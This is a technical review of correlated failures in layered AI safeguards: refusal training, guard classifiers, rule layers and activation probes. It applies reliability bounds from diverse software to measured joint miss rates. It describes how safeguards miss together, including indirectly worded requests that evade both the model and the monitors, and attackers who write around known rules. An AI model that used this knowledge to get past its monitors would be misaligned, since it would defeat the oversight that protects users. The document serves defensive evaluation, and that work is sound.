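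$$\zeta(x)^2 + \operatorname{Var}_T\,\xi(x, T),$$

where $\xi(x,T)$ is the difficulty of $x$ after fixes based on test set $T$, and $\zeta(x)$ is its average over all the test sets that the programmers might have used.

Suppose half of the attack collections a developer might use for training contain something close to a particular attack. A classifier always catches the attack if it was trained on one of those collections and always misses it otherwise. Two classifiers trained on separately chosen collections both miss the attack with probability 1/4. If they share a collection, the probability is 1/2.

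Developers may still have reason to share their attack collections. Popov and Littlewood note that if tests are hard to create but easy to run, it may be better to merge the collections and use them on both programs. Merging makes the programs more alike, but it leaves fewer faults in each program and in the pair. A developer who wants few joint misses should accept more dependence if both safeguards improve enough to outweigh it.

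Testing two programs by comparing their outputs may not reveal failures that are identical in both. Suppose safeguards A and B each miss 100 of 10,000 harmful inputs, including 10 that both miss. If the developer finds and corrects every disagreement without changing anything else, each safeguard will miss only those 10. Their joint miss rate will still be 10 in 10,000, but B's miss rate on the inputs A misses will have risen from 10% to 100%.

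When two safeguards come from different processes, a shared test set can raise or lower their dependence. A developer can also aim for negative dependence by training B on inputs that A missed. The safeguards are then no longer independent draws, so the Eckhardt–Lee formula doesn't apply. Whether B catches new inputs that get past A depends on how well that training generalises.

### Bounds from the hardest and easiest inputs

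Nobody knows the whole difficulty function of a real safeguard. *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function* (Bishop and Strigini, 2014) derives limits from only the extremes of that function. It assumes that both safeguards have the same difficulty function and miss independently on any given input.

If no input has a difficulty above $\theta_{\max}$, then $\theta(x)^2 \le \theta_{\max}\,\theta(x)$ for every input, and averaging gives

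$$\mathrm{E}[j] \le \theta_{\max}\,p.$$

For an average miss rate of 1% and a maximum difficulty of 0.2, the limit is 0.002, or 20 joint misses in 10,000. By the same argument, the limit for three safeguards is $\theta_{\max}^2\,p$, so adding a third safeguard would lower it to 4 in 10,000.

Knowing the lowest difficulty, $\theta_{\min}$, helps further. Since $(\theta_{\max} - \theta(x))(\theta(x) - \theta_{\min})$ is never negative, multiplying out and averaging gives

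$$\mathrm{E}[j] \le (\theta_{\max} + \theta_{\min})\,p - \theta_{\max}\theta_{\min}.$$

An analyst might know only that the hardest input is at most $k$ times as hard as the easiest. Substituting $\theta_{\max} = k\,\theta_{\min}$ and choosing the $\theta_{\min}$ that makes the right-hand side largest gives

$$\mathrm{E}[j] \le \frac{(k+1)^2}{4k}\,p^2, \qquad \text{provided that } p \le \frac{2}{k+1}.$$

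For $p$ = 1% and $k$ = 10, the limit is about 3 in 10,000. In the worst case, one input in eleven has a difficulty of 5.5% and the rest have a difficulty of 0.55%. The condition on $p$ keeps the worst-case difficulties from exceeding 1. If $k$ is too large to meet this condition, the analyst can set $\theta_{\max}$ to 1 and $\theta_{\min}$ to $1/k$ in the previous formula. With $p$ still at 1%, the limit is about 26 in 10,000 for $k$ = 100 and 90 in 10,000 for $k$ = 1,000.

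Bishop and Strigini point out that, oddly, the bound based on $k$ is low only if the easiest inputs are not too easy. A good classifier might miss a blatant request in one training run out of a million and a clever one in half of them. Then $k$ is 500,000 and the bound is almost 100 in 10,000, which probably makes it of little use for AI safeguards. The bound based on $\theta_{\max}$ avoids this problem, but it doesn't help if every safeguard the process produces misses the same attack, since $\theta_{\max}$ is then 1.

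If only a share $\gamma$ of harmful inputs has a difficulty above some level $\theta$, the analyst can treat those inputs as certain joint misses and apply the first bound to the rest:

$$\mathrm{E}[j] \le \gamma + \theta p.$$

With $\gamma$ at 1 in 1,000, $\theta$ at 0.2 and $p$ at 1%, the expected joint miss rate is at most 30 in 10,000.

### Where the difficulty values would come from

Bishop and Strigini say there is currently no credible way to estimate difficulty for a specific safety application. They have good data for one simple programming exercise, taken from about 3,000 people's first attempts. Between 10% and 23% of the programs failed on any given input, so $k$ was only 2.25.

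In the paper's example of an industrial shutdown system, the difficulty of each kind of demand had to be guessed from the amount of logic it uses. Combining this with a fault rate from a survey of 96 controller programs gave difficulties between 0.66% and 3.78%. With an assumed average failure rate of 1%, the bound based on the maximum difficulty is 3.8 in 10,000. The paper's table gives 2.5 in 10,000 for the bound that uses both the minimum and maximum, and 2.6 in 10,000 for the bound that uses their ratio, but the formulas give 1.9 and 2.0. The paper describes the method as work in progress.

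Machine learning may make estimation easier, because retraining a small classifier twenty times costs much less than hiring twenty programming teams. But if the retrained classifiers differ only in their random starting points, they show only how hard inputs are for classifiers trained in that one way, and they may share weaknesses that another team's classifier would not have. A test set also can't establish the maximum difficulty of inputs outside it. Once a developer has the retrained classifiers, running pairs of them on the same inputs gives a direct estimate of $\mathrm{E}[j]$.

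### An average over pairs is not a limit for one pair

The Bishop–Strigini limits apply to the average over all pairs a process might produce. A developer deploys one pair, and its joint miss rate can be higher.

Suppose a training process is equally likely to produce a classifier that misses inputs 1 to 100 out of 10,000 or one that misses inputs 101 to 200. Each of these 200 inputs has a difficulty of 0.5, so the limit on the expected joint miss rate is 50 in 10,000, which is also the exact expected rate. But half of the pairs have 100 joint misses and the other half have none, so no pair has 50.

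The Knight–Leveson experiment shows similar variation among real programs. Groups of three programs deciding by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, but some groups were less reliable than some single programs. The dependence is also positive only on average. Bishop and Strigini note that the expected joint failure rate can exceed the product even if most pairs have zero or negative dependence.

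The formulas do apply to a single deployed pair if its safeguards behave randomly. For example, a language model that samples its answers may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. Let $\theta_A(x)$ be the chance that the model complies with request $x$, and $\theta_B(x)$ the chance that the classifier misses it. If the model's sampling is independent of the classifier's decision, the pair's joint miss rate is $j = \mathrm{E}[\theta_A(X)\theta_B(X)]$. If the model has at most a 20% chance of complying with each harmful request, the joint miss rate is at most 20% of the classifier's miss rate.

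However, that limit applies only to a single attempt. If an attacker can send the same request ten times and the answers are independent, a 20% chance of compliance on each attempt becomes an 89% chance of compliance at least once. A classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same text would miss all ten attempts if it missed the first.

### Separate miss rates for each class of input

A tester can avoid both the averaging over imaginary safeguards and the independence assumption by dividing harmful inputs into classes. Suppose class $i$ makes up a share $f_i$ of harmful inputs, and A and B miss shares $p_i$ and $q_i$ of it. The overall joint miss rate is the weighted sum of the joint miss rates in the classes, as Littlewood and colleagues set out, and the Fréchet ceiling applies within each class. Therefore

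$$j \le \sum_i f_i \min(p_i, q_i).$$

This limit applies to the deployed pair and requires only separate tests of A and B on each class. It can't exceed the ordinary Fréchet ceiling, and dividing the classes further can only lower it or leave it unchanged. *Estimating bounds on the reliability of diverse systems* (2003) reports that such bounds depend heavily on how failure rates vary between classes, and that they sometimes come very close to the true joint failure rate.

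Suppose that 5% of harmful inputs are hard for safeguard A, and that B has no trouble with them.

| Class | Inputs | A misses | B misses | Most joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for A | 9,500 | 19 (0.2%) | 99 (1.04%) | 19 |
| Hard for A | 500 | 81 (16.2%) | 1 (0.2%) | 1 |
| All | 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 100 (1%) | 20 |

The ceiling falls from 100 to 20 in 10,000, or from 1% to 0.2%, without any assumption about dependence within the classes. If B instead had the same weakness as A, missing 19 of the first class and 81 of the second, the ceiling would stay at 100. In general, the ceiling falls only if A is better than B on some class and worse on another, so separating easy inputs from hard ones is not enough by itself.

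The ceiling in the table also holds if the mix of attacks changes. If attackers switched entirely to inputs that are hard for A, A's miss rate would rise from 1% to 16.2%, but the joint miss rate would still be at most 0.2%. This assumes that the miss rates within each class stay the same. The test results for a class would no longer be valid if attackers searched within it for inputs that both safeguards miss.

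Knowing the miss rates within each class can also raise the floor. If the dependence is positive within every class, the joint miss rate is at least $\sum_i f_i p_i q_i$. When both safeguards are weak on the same 500 inputs, this raises the floor to 13 in 10,000, from 1 in 10,000 when the analyst knows only the overall rates. When their weaknesses differ as in the table, the floor is 0.4 in 10,000, which is below 1 in 10,000, so positive dependence within every class doesn't imply positive dependence overall.

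Sometimes a tester has results by class of input for only one safeguard. *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2004) examines such a case in a nuclear reactor's protection system. Engineers had estimated how often the hardware in one channel failed on each of fewer than 20 types of demand, but they had only an overall failure rate for the software in the other channel. The paper finds the worst case by assigning as many software failures as possible to the type of demand on which the hardware fails most often, then to the type with the next highest hardware failure rate, and so on.

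For safeguard A in the table, the worst case puts all 100 of B's misses among the 500 inputs that are hard for A. B then misses 20% of that class. If A and B miss independently within the class, their joint miss rate is 0.05 × 0.162 × 0.2, or about 16 in 10,000. Without the independence assumption, B could miss exactly the same 100 inputs as A, and the ceiling would be back at 1%.

The same analysis shows that if one channel's failure rate is the same for every class, the channels fail independently, however much the other's rate varies. A random audit comes close to this. If staff examine a random half of all exchanges and recognise every harmful one they see, the audit misses half of the harmful exchanges in any class, including half of those that A misses. But if some harmful exchanges also fool the staff, the audit misses those more often, so its failure rate varies too.

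### The common-cause floor

Eslamimehr represents a common cause as a condition that occurs with probability at most $\gamma$. When it is absent, the safeguards miss independently, at rates of at most $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_n$. In the worst case they all miss whenever it is present, so

$$j \le \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon_1 \varepsilon_2 \cdots \varepsilon_n.$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 in 1,000 and every safeguard misses 1% of harmful inputs when the common cause is absent. The ceiling is 11 in 10,000 for two safeguards and just over 10 in 10,000 for three, and adding more safeguards cannot bring it below 10 in 10,000. A developer who has to show a joint miss rate of at most 1 in 10,000 must first show that the common cause affects at most 1 in 10,000 harmful inputs.

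The developer can't demonstrate a joint miss rate below this floor, but the actual rate could be lower because some safeguards may still work when the common cause is present. The actual rate could also be above the formula's ceiling if the safeguards share weaknesses that the chosen common cause doesn't cover. For example, an analyst might count an error in the written policy as the common cause and overlook a language that all the classifiers handle badly.

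Other industries have imposed similar floors. *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2002) describes minimum values for the failure rate that engineers may claim for a redundant system, or for the probability of a second failure after a first. It calls these limits rules of thumb that may lack a solid scientific basis, and notes that there is little experience with software to base them on. There is even less experience with AI safeguards, so a developer who sets $\gamma$ by convention should not treat the result as a measurement.

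### A safeguard that may be perfect

One argument does allow multiplication without assuming that two safeguards fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex channel A, which will sometimes fail, and a channel B that is simple enough to have no faults at all. "Perfect" here means that B would never have a critical failure, however long it ran. If B is imperfect with probability $r$, then

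$$\mathrm{E}[j] \le p\,r.$$

The pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B contains a fault doesn't depend on which input arrives next, so these two probabilities multiply. Their product is an upper bound because it counts an imperfect B as failing whenever A does. If A misses 1% of inputs and B has a 10% chance of being imperfect, the expected joint miss rate is at most 10 in 10,000. This is again an average, because the actual rate is zero if B is perfect and could be as high as 1% if it is not.

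The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it was fault-free, while its backup was a much simpler hard-wired system. To support a small $r$, Littlewood and Rushby would want a formal specification that captures the critical requirements, a proof that the channel meets it, and tests without failures. An assessor's doubts about $p$ and $r$ may also be related, in which case multiplying the best estimate of each isn't enough.

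This argument doesn't help with a learned classifier that has a 1% miss rate. The classifier is certainly imperfect, so $r$ is 1 and the bound is just A's miss rate. The argument would help little more if the classifier had no recorded misses, because nobody has a formal specification of "harmful request" against which to prove it correct. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) extends the argument to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure rate is practically zero, but a 1% miss rate is far too high to qualify.

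A simple rule enforced outside the model is a better candidate. For example, a payment system could reject every transfer above a fixed amount unless it has a valid signature from a human. Eslamimehr's design has a similar rule that classifiers can't authorise disclosing a user's data to outsiders. He verified it with a model checker, a program that searches all the states of a simplified model of the system for violations, so the proof covers that simplified model and not the deployed code. Rules like these can be perfect only for harms that require the blocked action. A payment rule might stop a language model from emptying a bank account, but it wouldn't stop the model from explaining how to make a nerve agent.

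## Do learned classifiers miss the same inputs?

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites two 2026 preprints in which researchers repeated Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of programming teams and again found many shared failures. Learned classifiers often have more in common than the programming teams did, because developers train them on overlapping text and sometimes start from the same base model.

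Chenglin Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* directly measures the overlap for safeguards on AI agents, which can run commands or change files on a user's behalf. Before the agent acts, each safeguard reads the proposed action and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. A review verdict passes the decision to a person.

Yang ran a rule layer and four language-model judges on the same 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. The rule layer is a list of 174 text patterns, and the judges are general-purpose chat models, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Yang reports every result under two definitions of a miss. Under both, a safeguard misses a harmful action if it allows the action or only warns about it. The primary definition counts a request for review as a catch, and the strict definition counts it as a miss. The OpenAI judge asked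 for review of 47 harmful actions, which raises its misses from 8 under the primary definition to 55 under the strict one.

### Judges overlap with each other, but hardly with the rules

Under the primary definition, the judges Claude Haiku and Claude Opus each miss 59 of the 560 harmful actions (10.5%). If their misses were independent, both judges would miss about 1.1% of the actions, but they both miss 5.2% (29 actions). Each judge therefore misses about half of the actions the other misses. The rule layer misses 75 actions (13.4%). Opus also misses 7 of these, so the joint miss rate is 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

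The other pairs show the same split.

| Pairs | Definition of a miss | Median phi | Range of phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (6 pairs) | Primary | 0.34 | 0.15 to 0.60 |
| Two judges (6 pairs) | Strict | 0.43 | 0.33 to 0.60 |
| Rule layer and a judge (4 pairs) | Primary | 0.00 | −0.04 to 0.04 |
| Rule layer and a judge (4 pairs) | Strict | 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.05 |

Chance cannot plausibly explain the overlap in any of the six judge pairs under either definition, but it could explain the small correlations in all four pairs with the rule layer.

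Yang also expresses the overlap as the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate. If $g$ is the geometric mean of the safeguards' miss rates, that number is

$$n = \frac{\ln j}{\ln g}.$$

Under the strict definition, two judges are worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rule layer with one judge is worth 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges miss the same 19 of the 560 actions. If their misses were independent, the expected number would be fewer than one. Adding the rule layer reduces the number of missed actions to 2.

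Using judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between them. A fifth judge, from DeepSeek, had a phi of 0.40 to 0.50 with each of the other four under the strict definition, and 0.06 with the rule layer.

The correlations varied less than the miss rates. When Yang repeated the test with fixed model versions, an older version of Claude Sonnet missed 31 actions under the strict definition and the newer one missed 107. But phi stayed between 0.34 and 0.58 between judges, and near zero between the rule layer and the judges.

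### Why a phi near zero did not establish independence

A test that finds no dependence may have too little data to detect it. Yang therefore ran an equivalence test, which succeeds only if the data rule out every odds ratio outside a range chosen in advance, here 0.5 to 2. Success would have been useful because, when two safeguards each miss 1% of harmful inputs and have an odds ratio of 2, only about 2 in 10,000 harmful inputs get past both.

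None of the four rule–judge pairs passed. Three could not have passed, because they had so few joint misses that the interval would have been too wide even around an odds ratio of 1. For the OpenAI judge, the interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02 under the primary definition. The rule layer and Claude Sonnet had enough data, but their interval, 0.36 to 1.35, extended below the permitted range. Under the strict definition their interval fitted inside the range, but the result did not hold after a correction for testing four pairs. The second test, which used the bound on phi described earlier, was inconclusive because a plainly dependent pair of judges also passed it.

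Only the upper end of each interval matters for an upper bound on joint misses, because an odds ratio below 0.5 would mean less overlap than expected under independence. The upper ends for Opus and Sonnet are below 2 under both definitions, so a one-sided test might have succeeded for these two pairs. However, someone would have to choose that test before seeing the data.

The mix of actions is a more serious problem. Yang took them from three collections, one of which covers cloud systems and other areas that the rules were not written for. The rule layer missed 46 of the 87 harmful actions in that collection (53%), compared with about 6% in the other two. But none of the four judges missed more than 4 of the same actions under the primary definition.

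Pooling the collections therefore lowers the correlation, as it did for the specialised text and image safeguards described earlier. The odds ratios for the four rule–judge pairs range from 0.72 to 2.19 unadjusted, and from 1.74 to 3.96 after adjusting for the collection each action came from. Chance could still explain all of them, but the adjusted ratios suggest that, among actions of the same kind, the rule layer and the judges may be positively dependent.

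Because the mix is uneven, counting misses by collection also gives a lower ceiling on shared misses without any joint test. In the three collections, the rule layer missed 8, 21 and 46 harmful actions. Opus missed only one action in the last collection, so the two can share at most 8 + 21 + 1 = 30 misses. The overall miss rates alone give a ceiling of 59, and the two actually shared 7 misses.

The near-zero correlation did not fully hold on a dataset built by another research team. Yang tested the rule layer and three judges on 558 risky command-line scripts from RedCode-Exec, and every safeguard missed most of them. On a scale where 0 is the greatest possible overlap in misses and 1 is independence, rule–judge pairs scored 0.43 to 0.49 under the strict definition, and pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. Rule–judge pairs still overlapped less, but they were only about halfway to independence.

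Low correlation also helps less when one safeguard is weak. A rule layer that misses 53% of harmful actions lets through about half of what an independent judge misses. Improving the rules does not necessarily reduce joint failures. Yang added cloud rules that cut the rule layer's misses from 78 to 62 under the strict definition, but all four judges already caught each of the 15 actions that the layer newly caught in the cloud collection. The added rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

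### How much of the overlap comes from hard inputs?

If difficulty explained all of the overlap in the judges' misses, as in the Eckhardt–Lee model, their misses would be independent among equally hard inputs, and the limits based on the difficulty function would apply.

Yang tried to estimate how much of the excess overlap is explained by difficulty. The difficulty score for an action was the share of safeguards outside the pair that missed it. The estimate depended on which safeguards were used to compute the score.

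| Safeguards used to score difficulty | Share explained, primary definition | Share explained, strict definition |
|---|---|---|
| The other two judges | 54% | 62% |
| The other two judges and the rule layer | 32% | 48% |

The rule layer's misses are a poor guide to which actions are hard to judge, so including them adds noise to the score. Leaving them out means the score depends only on the other two judges. If all chat models share a blind spot, those two will also miss the affected actions, and the score will count the blind spot as difficulty. Two judges also give only three levels of difficulty, since both, one or neither can miss an action. The unexplained part could be difficulty that the score doesn't capture or a weakness that the pair shares for some other reason.

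There was no evidence that hidden commands are a weakness the judges share. Actions that hid a command, for example by encoding it, fooled two judges at once less often than other actions did. But this comparison rests on at most three joint misses per pair of judges.

The explanation for the overlap doesn't change the joint miss rate on these actions, but it matters to a developer who wants to predict the overlap on new inputs or know whether a differently trained judge would reduce it.

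### Agreement on wrong answers and lost votes

Some of the best-known studies of correlated errors don't measure joint misses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, the models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice would give 33%. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

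This measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong. A classifier that can only block or allow has one way to miss a harmful input, so two such classifiers would score 100% whatever their joint miss rate.

Models can often choose the same wrong answer when they err, yet rarely all err on the same question. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, but all 15 models were wrong together on only 1.6% of the questions.

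*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much more often two models agree than independent models of the same accuracy would. It compares 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and finds that models' mistakes become more alike as their accuracy rises. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, so on multiple-choice questions it too depends on which wrong answers the models choose.

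For plain yes/no verdicts, the measure reduces to an older one called error consistency, which can be converted into a joint miss rate. On harmful inputs, two safeguards agree if both miss or both catch. Substituting the cells of the two-by-two table gives

$$k = \frac{2(j - pq)}{p + q - 2pq}.$$

If the two miss rates are equal, $k$ equals phi. Goel and colleagues' figures cannot be converted to phi this way because they come from multiple-choice questions. But the trend they report is a reason to doubt that dependence will weaken as classifiers improve.

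A third kind of study measures lost votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges from seven model families how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average phi between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of effective votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.2.$$

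This number applies to panels that decide by majority. A stack of safeguards stops an input if any member blocks it, so it fails only when every member misses the input. Kohli also reports that all nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence would predict fewer than one. By Yang's formula, the nine judges are worth about 2.6 layers, which differs from the majority-vote number for the same panel. The errors include every kind of wrong label, so they are only indirect evidence about missed harmful inputs.

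Difficulty explained much less in Kohli's data than in Yang's. When Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them, the groups accounted for only 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy compared with independent judges, or 14% with finer groups. The models' shared errors apparently don't come mainly from the items that people disagree about.

### Other measurements of joint errors

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) count how often two models both accept the same false claim. This is a joint miss rate, with false claims in place of harmful inputs. They tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets, both by asking each model whether the claim was true and by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations.

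With thresholds set so that both methods accepted equally many claims, pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of false claims when asked, and pairs of probes both accepted 9.1%. If errors had been independent, the rates would have been 9.3% and 5.4%. The probes had a lower joint rate because each made fewer errors, though their errors were slightly more correlated (phi was 0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the answers). One type of probe showed positive dependence in all 498 combinations of model pair and dataset, and another type did in 89% of them.

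Choosing models from different families reduced phi from 0.36 to 0.26 for one type of probe, but the joint error rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For the other type, the joint error rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A developer who picks a less accurate second model for diversity could easily end up with more joint misses.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a lower bound on the joint error rate that requires no labelled data. They paired each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two was true. If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one. The joint error rate is therefore at least the share of pairs on which this happens. Unlabelled data give no comparably useful upper bound, because agreement on a falsehood looks the same as agreement on the truth.

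Pairwise results can understate how often larger groups fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%) that all 67 tested models got wrong. A Gaussian copula fitted to the joint error rate of every pair predicted 2.3%. A Clayton copula, which allows for tail dependence, predicted 2.6% when fitted to the average pair. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, but we would expect a gap like this if all the models fail on a few problems for a common reason.

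Wrong labels can also make two safeguards appear to miss the same inputs. Suppose 50 of 10,000 supposedly harmful test inputs are harmless, and both safeguards rightly let them through. If each safeguard appears to miss 100 inputs, at least half of its apparent misses will be shared, even if the two never miss a harmful input together. At miss rates of 1%, testers need to check the labels of the joint misses by hand.

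### Classifiers trained on another's misses

A safeguard trained on another's mistakes is the best candidate for negative dependence. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) train probes on the internal activations of an existing safety classifier to predict when its verdict is wrong. If a probe predicts that a verdict is more likely wrong than right, the system reverses it.

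In tests with three classifiers and two datasets, the probes caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had passed, so their conditional miss rate was between 19% and 71%. If those rates held for a classifier that misses 1% of harmful inputs, between 19 and 71 in 10,000 harmful inputs would get past both. The probes read the classifier's own network, so two safeguards that use the same model don't necessarily miss all the same inputs.

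Some of the gain may come from blocking more of everything. For Beaver, the classifier with the 81% figure, the share of harmless items blocked rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. This can't explain the whole gain, because for Llama Guard 3 on the other dataset, that share fell from 4.1% to 2.6% while the probes caught 35% of its misses. The lowest catch rate, 29%, was for WildGuard on data similar to its training data. A strong classifier's remaining misses may be the hardest for a second safeguard to catch.

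Negative dependence would mean that the probe misses a smaller share of the classifier's misses than of harmful inputs in general. These results do not show this, because the probe that checks for misses runs only on items the classifier passed and so has no miss rate on harmful inputs in general. Its miss rate on the classifier's misses is still enough to bound joint misses. But the full system may miss more than that bound, because a second probe can release items the classifier had rightly blocked.

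Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports another promising combination, a probe with a separate classifier. On about 7,000 exchanges from attempts to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Spearman's rho was lower for this pair than for two separate classifiers. The pair also stopped more attacks than the two classifiers combined. As shown earlier, the lower rho is weak evidence about rare joint misses. The increase in attacks stopped is better evidence, but the combined system averages the two scores, so its miss rate is not the rate at which the probe and the classifier would both miss if each decided separately.

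### What a developer can assume

The evidence supports positive dependence between two learned classifiers' misses, at least on ordinary test sets. The product of their miss rates is therefore a reasonable lower bound on their joint miss rate, but a poor estimate of it. No measurements so far justify assuming independence or negative dependence for a new pair. Positive quadrant dependence is plausible, but these studies don't test it because they mostly record verdicts at one threshold.

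A ceiling below the smaller miss rate has much weaker support. At the highest phi among Yang's judge pairs, 0.60, two classifiers that each missed 1% of harmful inputs would both miss 60 in 10,000. If the number of equivalent layers instead stayed between 1.22 and 1.44, the unrounded range for judge pairs under the strict definition, they would both miss between 13 and 36. Both calculations extrapolate from miss rates of around 10% to much lower ones, and better safeguards are harder to study. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), for example, a guard model that blocked 96% of attacks left too few misses to estimate correlation usefully.

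For a classifier and a fixed set of rules, the evidence supports a lower ceiling on the joint miss rate but does not settle whether their misses are positively or negatively correlated. If each missed 1% of inputs, the highest of Yang's adjusted odds ratios, 3.96, would mean about 4 joint misses in 10,000. An odds ratio of 10, near the top of the widest interval, would mean 8.5. These figures assume that the odds ratio stays the same at lower miss rates. The RedCode-Exec results also suggest that the overlap can be larger on other kinds of input.

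Outside a narrow domain, few sets of text-matching rules will miss as little as 1% of harmful inputs. If the rules miss half of them and the classifier misses 1%, both will miss 50 in 10,000 even if their misses are independent, which is half the Fréchet ceiling of 100. Yang also did not test adaptive attackers. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, which leaves only the classifier to catch it.

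## Do refusal training and the filters around it fail together?

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. Developers show the model examples of such requests with suitable refusals, or reward it for refusing during reinforcement learning. A refusal-trained model misses a harmful request when it complies with it. OpenAI says in its GPT-5 system card (2025) that focusing on refusals can make a model brittle when a request hides the user's intent. Filters around the model can make up for this only if they don't depend on the same clues as the model does.

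An input filter reads the user's request, an output filter reads the model's answer, and a probe reads the model's internal activations.

### What the layers have in common

Layers that look different often learn from the same data. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's researchers trained a probe and separate classifiers on the same kind of examples. The probe's labels came from another classifier, built from the same model that the probe reads, so a mistake in those labels could pass to the probe. Open guard models, which are language models that classify requests or answers as safe or unsafe, also overlap in their training data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tests nine of them, including two trained on one public collection, Aegis2.

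Layers can also share a definition of harm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics and used it to generate training data for both the input and output classifiers. If the list omits a kind of harm, neither classifier learns to block it. If the developer bases refusal training on the same list, the model may not learn to refuse it either.

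A probe reads the activations of the model it protects. If a harmful request barely registers as harmful in those activations, the model may comply and the probe may have no signal to detect.

The software that connects the layers can also make them fail together. While outside testers were attacking the system of Sharma and colleagues, a deployment error let them receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Adding another output classifier to the same software would probably not have helped.

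Some developers link the layers on purpose. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra says the model was trained to refuse more when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk. If the filters do the flagging, the model is stricter when they have caught something than when they have missed it. This makes the two layers' misses more positively dependent, even though it can only reduce the number of joint misses.

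### Filters miss more of what the model answers

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured the overlap without an attacker. Karne took 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks and had a language model write each in three wordings, from indirect to blunt, with the same aim. Karne then sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. A request counted as answered if the model complied at least once, which is the relevant count if a user can keep trying.

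Seven monitors judged the same requests. Four were guard models that read only the text, and three read Gemma's activations. Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts.

The table shows the results for WildGuard, one of the guard models. Karne doesn't report the joint miss rates, but they follow from the published catch rates.

| Wording | Model answers | WildGuard misses | WildGuard misses among answered requests | Both miss | Both miss if independent |
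|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 52.6% | 46% | 53% | 28% | 24% |
| Direct | 11.0% | 12% | 27% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Blunt | 1.9% | 1% | 25% | 0.46% | 0.02% |

The last row is close to the example of two safeguards that each miss 1%. The model answered 12 of the 647 blunt requests, and WildGuard missed 3 of those 12. That is 46 joint misses per 10,000 requests, compared with about 2 if the failures were independent and a Fréchet ceiling of about 100. Two other monitors, Qwen3Guard and a probe, each also missed about 1% of the blunt requests overall and 3 of the 12 that the model answered.

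With only 12 answered requests, WildGuard's true conditional miss rate could plausibly be from 5% to 57%. Even 5% is well above its overall miss rate of 1%. If two safeguards each missed 1% of requests and the conditional miss rate were 25%, both would miss the same 25 requests in every 10,000.

WildGuard's overall miss rate was about twelve times lower on blunt requests than on direct ones, but its conditional miss rate was nearly the same. The odds ratio on direct requests was about 3. A developer who assumed it would be the same on blunt requests would have predicted about 5 joint misses per 10,000, but the actual rate was 46 per 10,000.

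Mixing the wordings strengthens the dependence. In an equal mix of all three, the model answers 22% of requests and WildGuard misses 20%. Both fail on 10.4%, more than twice the 4.3% expected under independence, because indirect wording makes a request harder for both to catch. The Eckhardt–Lee model predicts this pattern when difficulty varies across requests.

Karne then looked for the cause inside Qwen3Guard. Karne left the text of indirect requests unchanged but shifted the guard's activations toward blunt wording, by the average difference between the two styles. The guard then flagged 100% of the requests that Gemma had answered, up from 26%. It seems to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, and Gemma's refusals depend on wording in much the same way. Karne warns that this is only one intervention on one guard.

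The three monitors that read Gemma's activations shared more of its misses than most of the four text guards did. For indirect requests, phi between a filter's misses and Gemma's was between 0.42 and 0.49 for the activation monitors and between 0.08 and 0.31 for the text guards, again calculated from the catch rates. Llama Guard 3 missed 96% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, but its phi is hard to compare with the others because it missed 85% of all indirect requests, which limits its phi to about 0.43.

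This is consistent with the lower rank correlation that *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports between a probe and a separate classifier. A probe may complement a separate classifier and still share weaknesses with the model it reads, so a developer choosing a third layer needs to check how much it overlaps with each of the other two.

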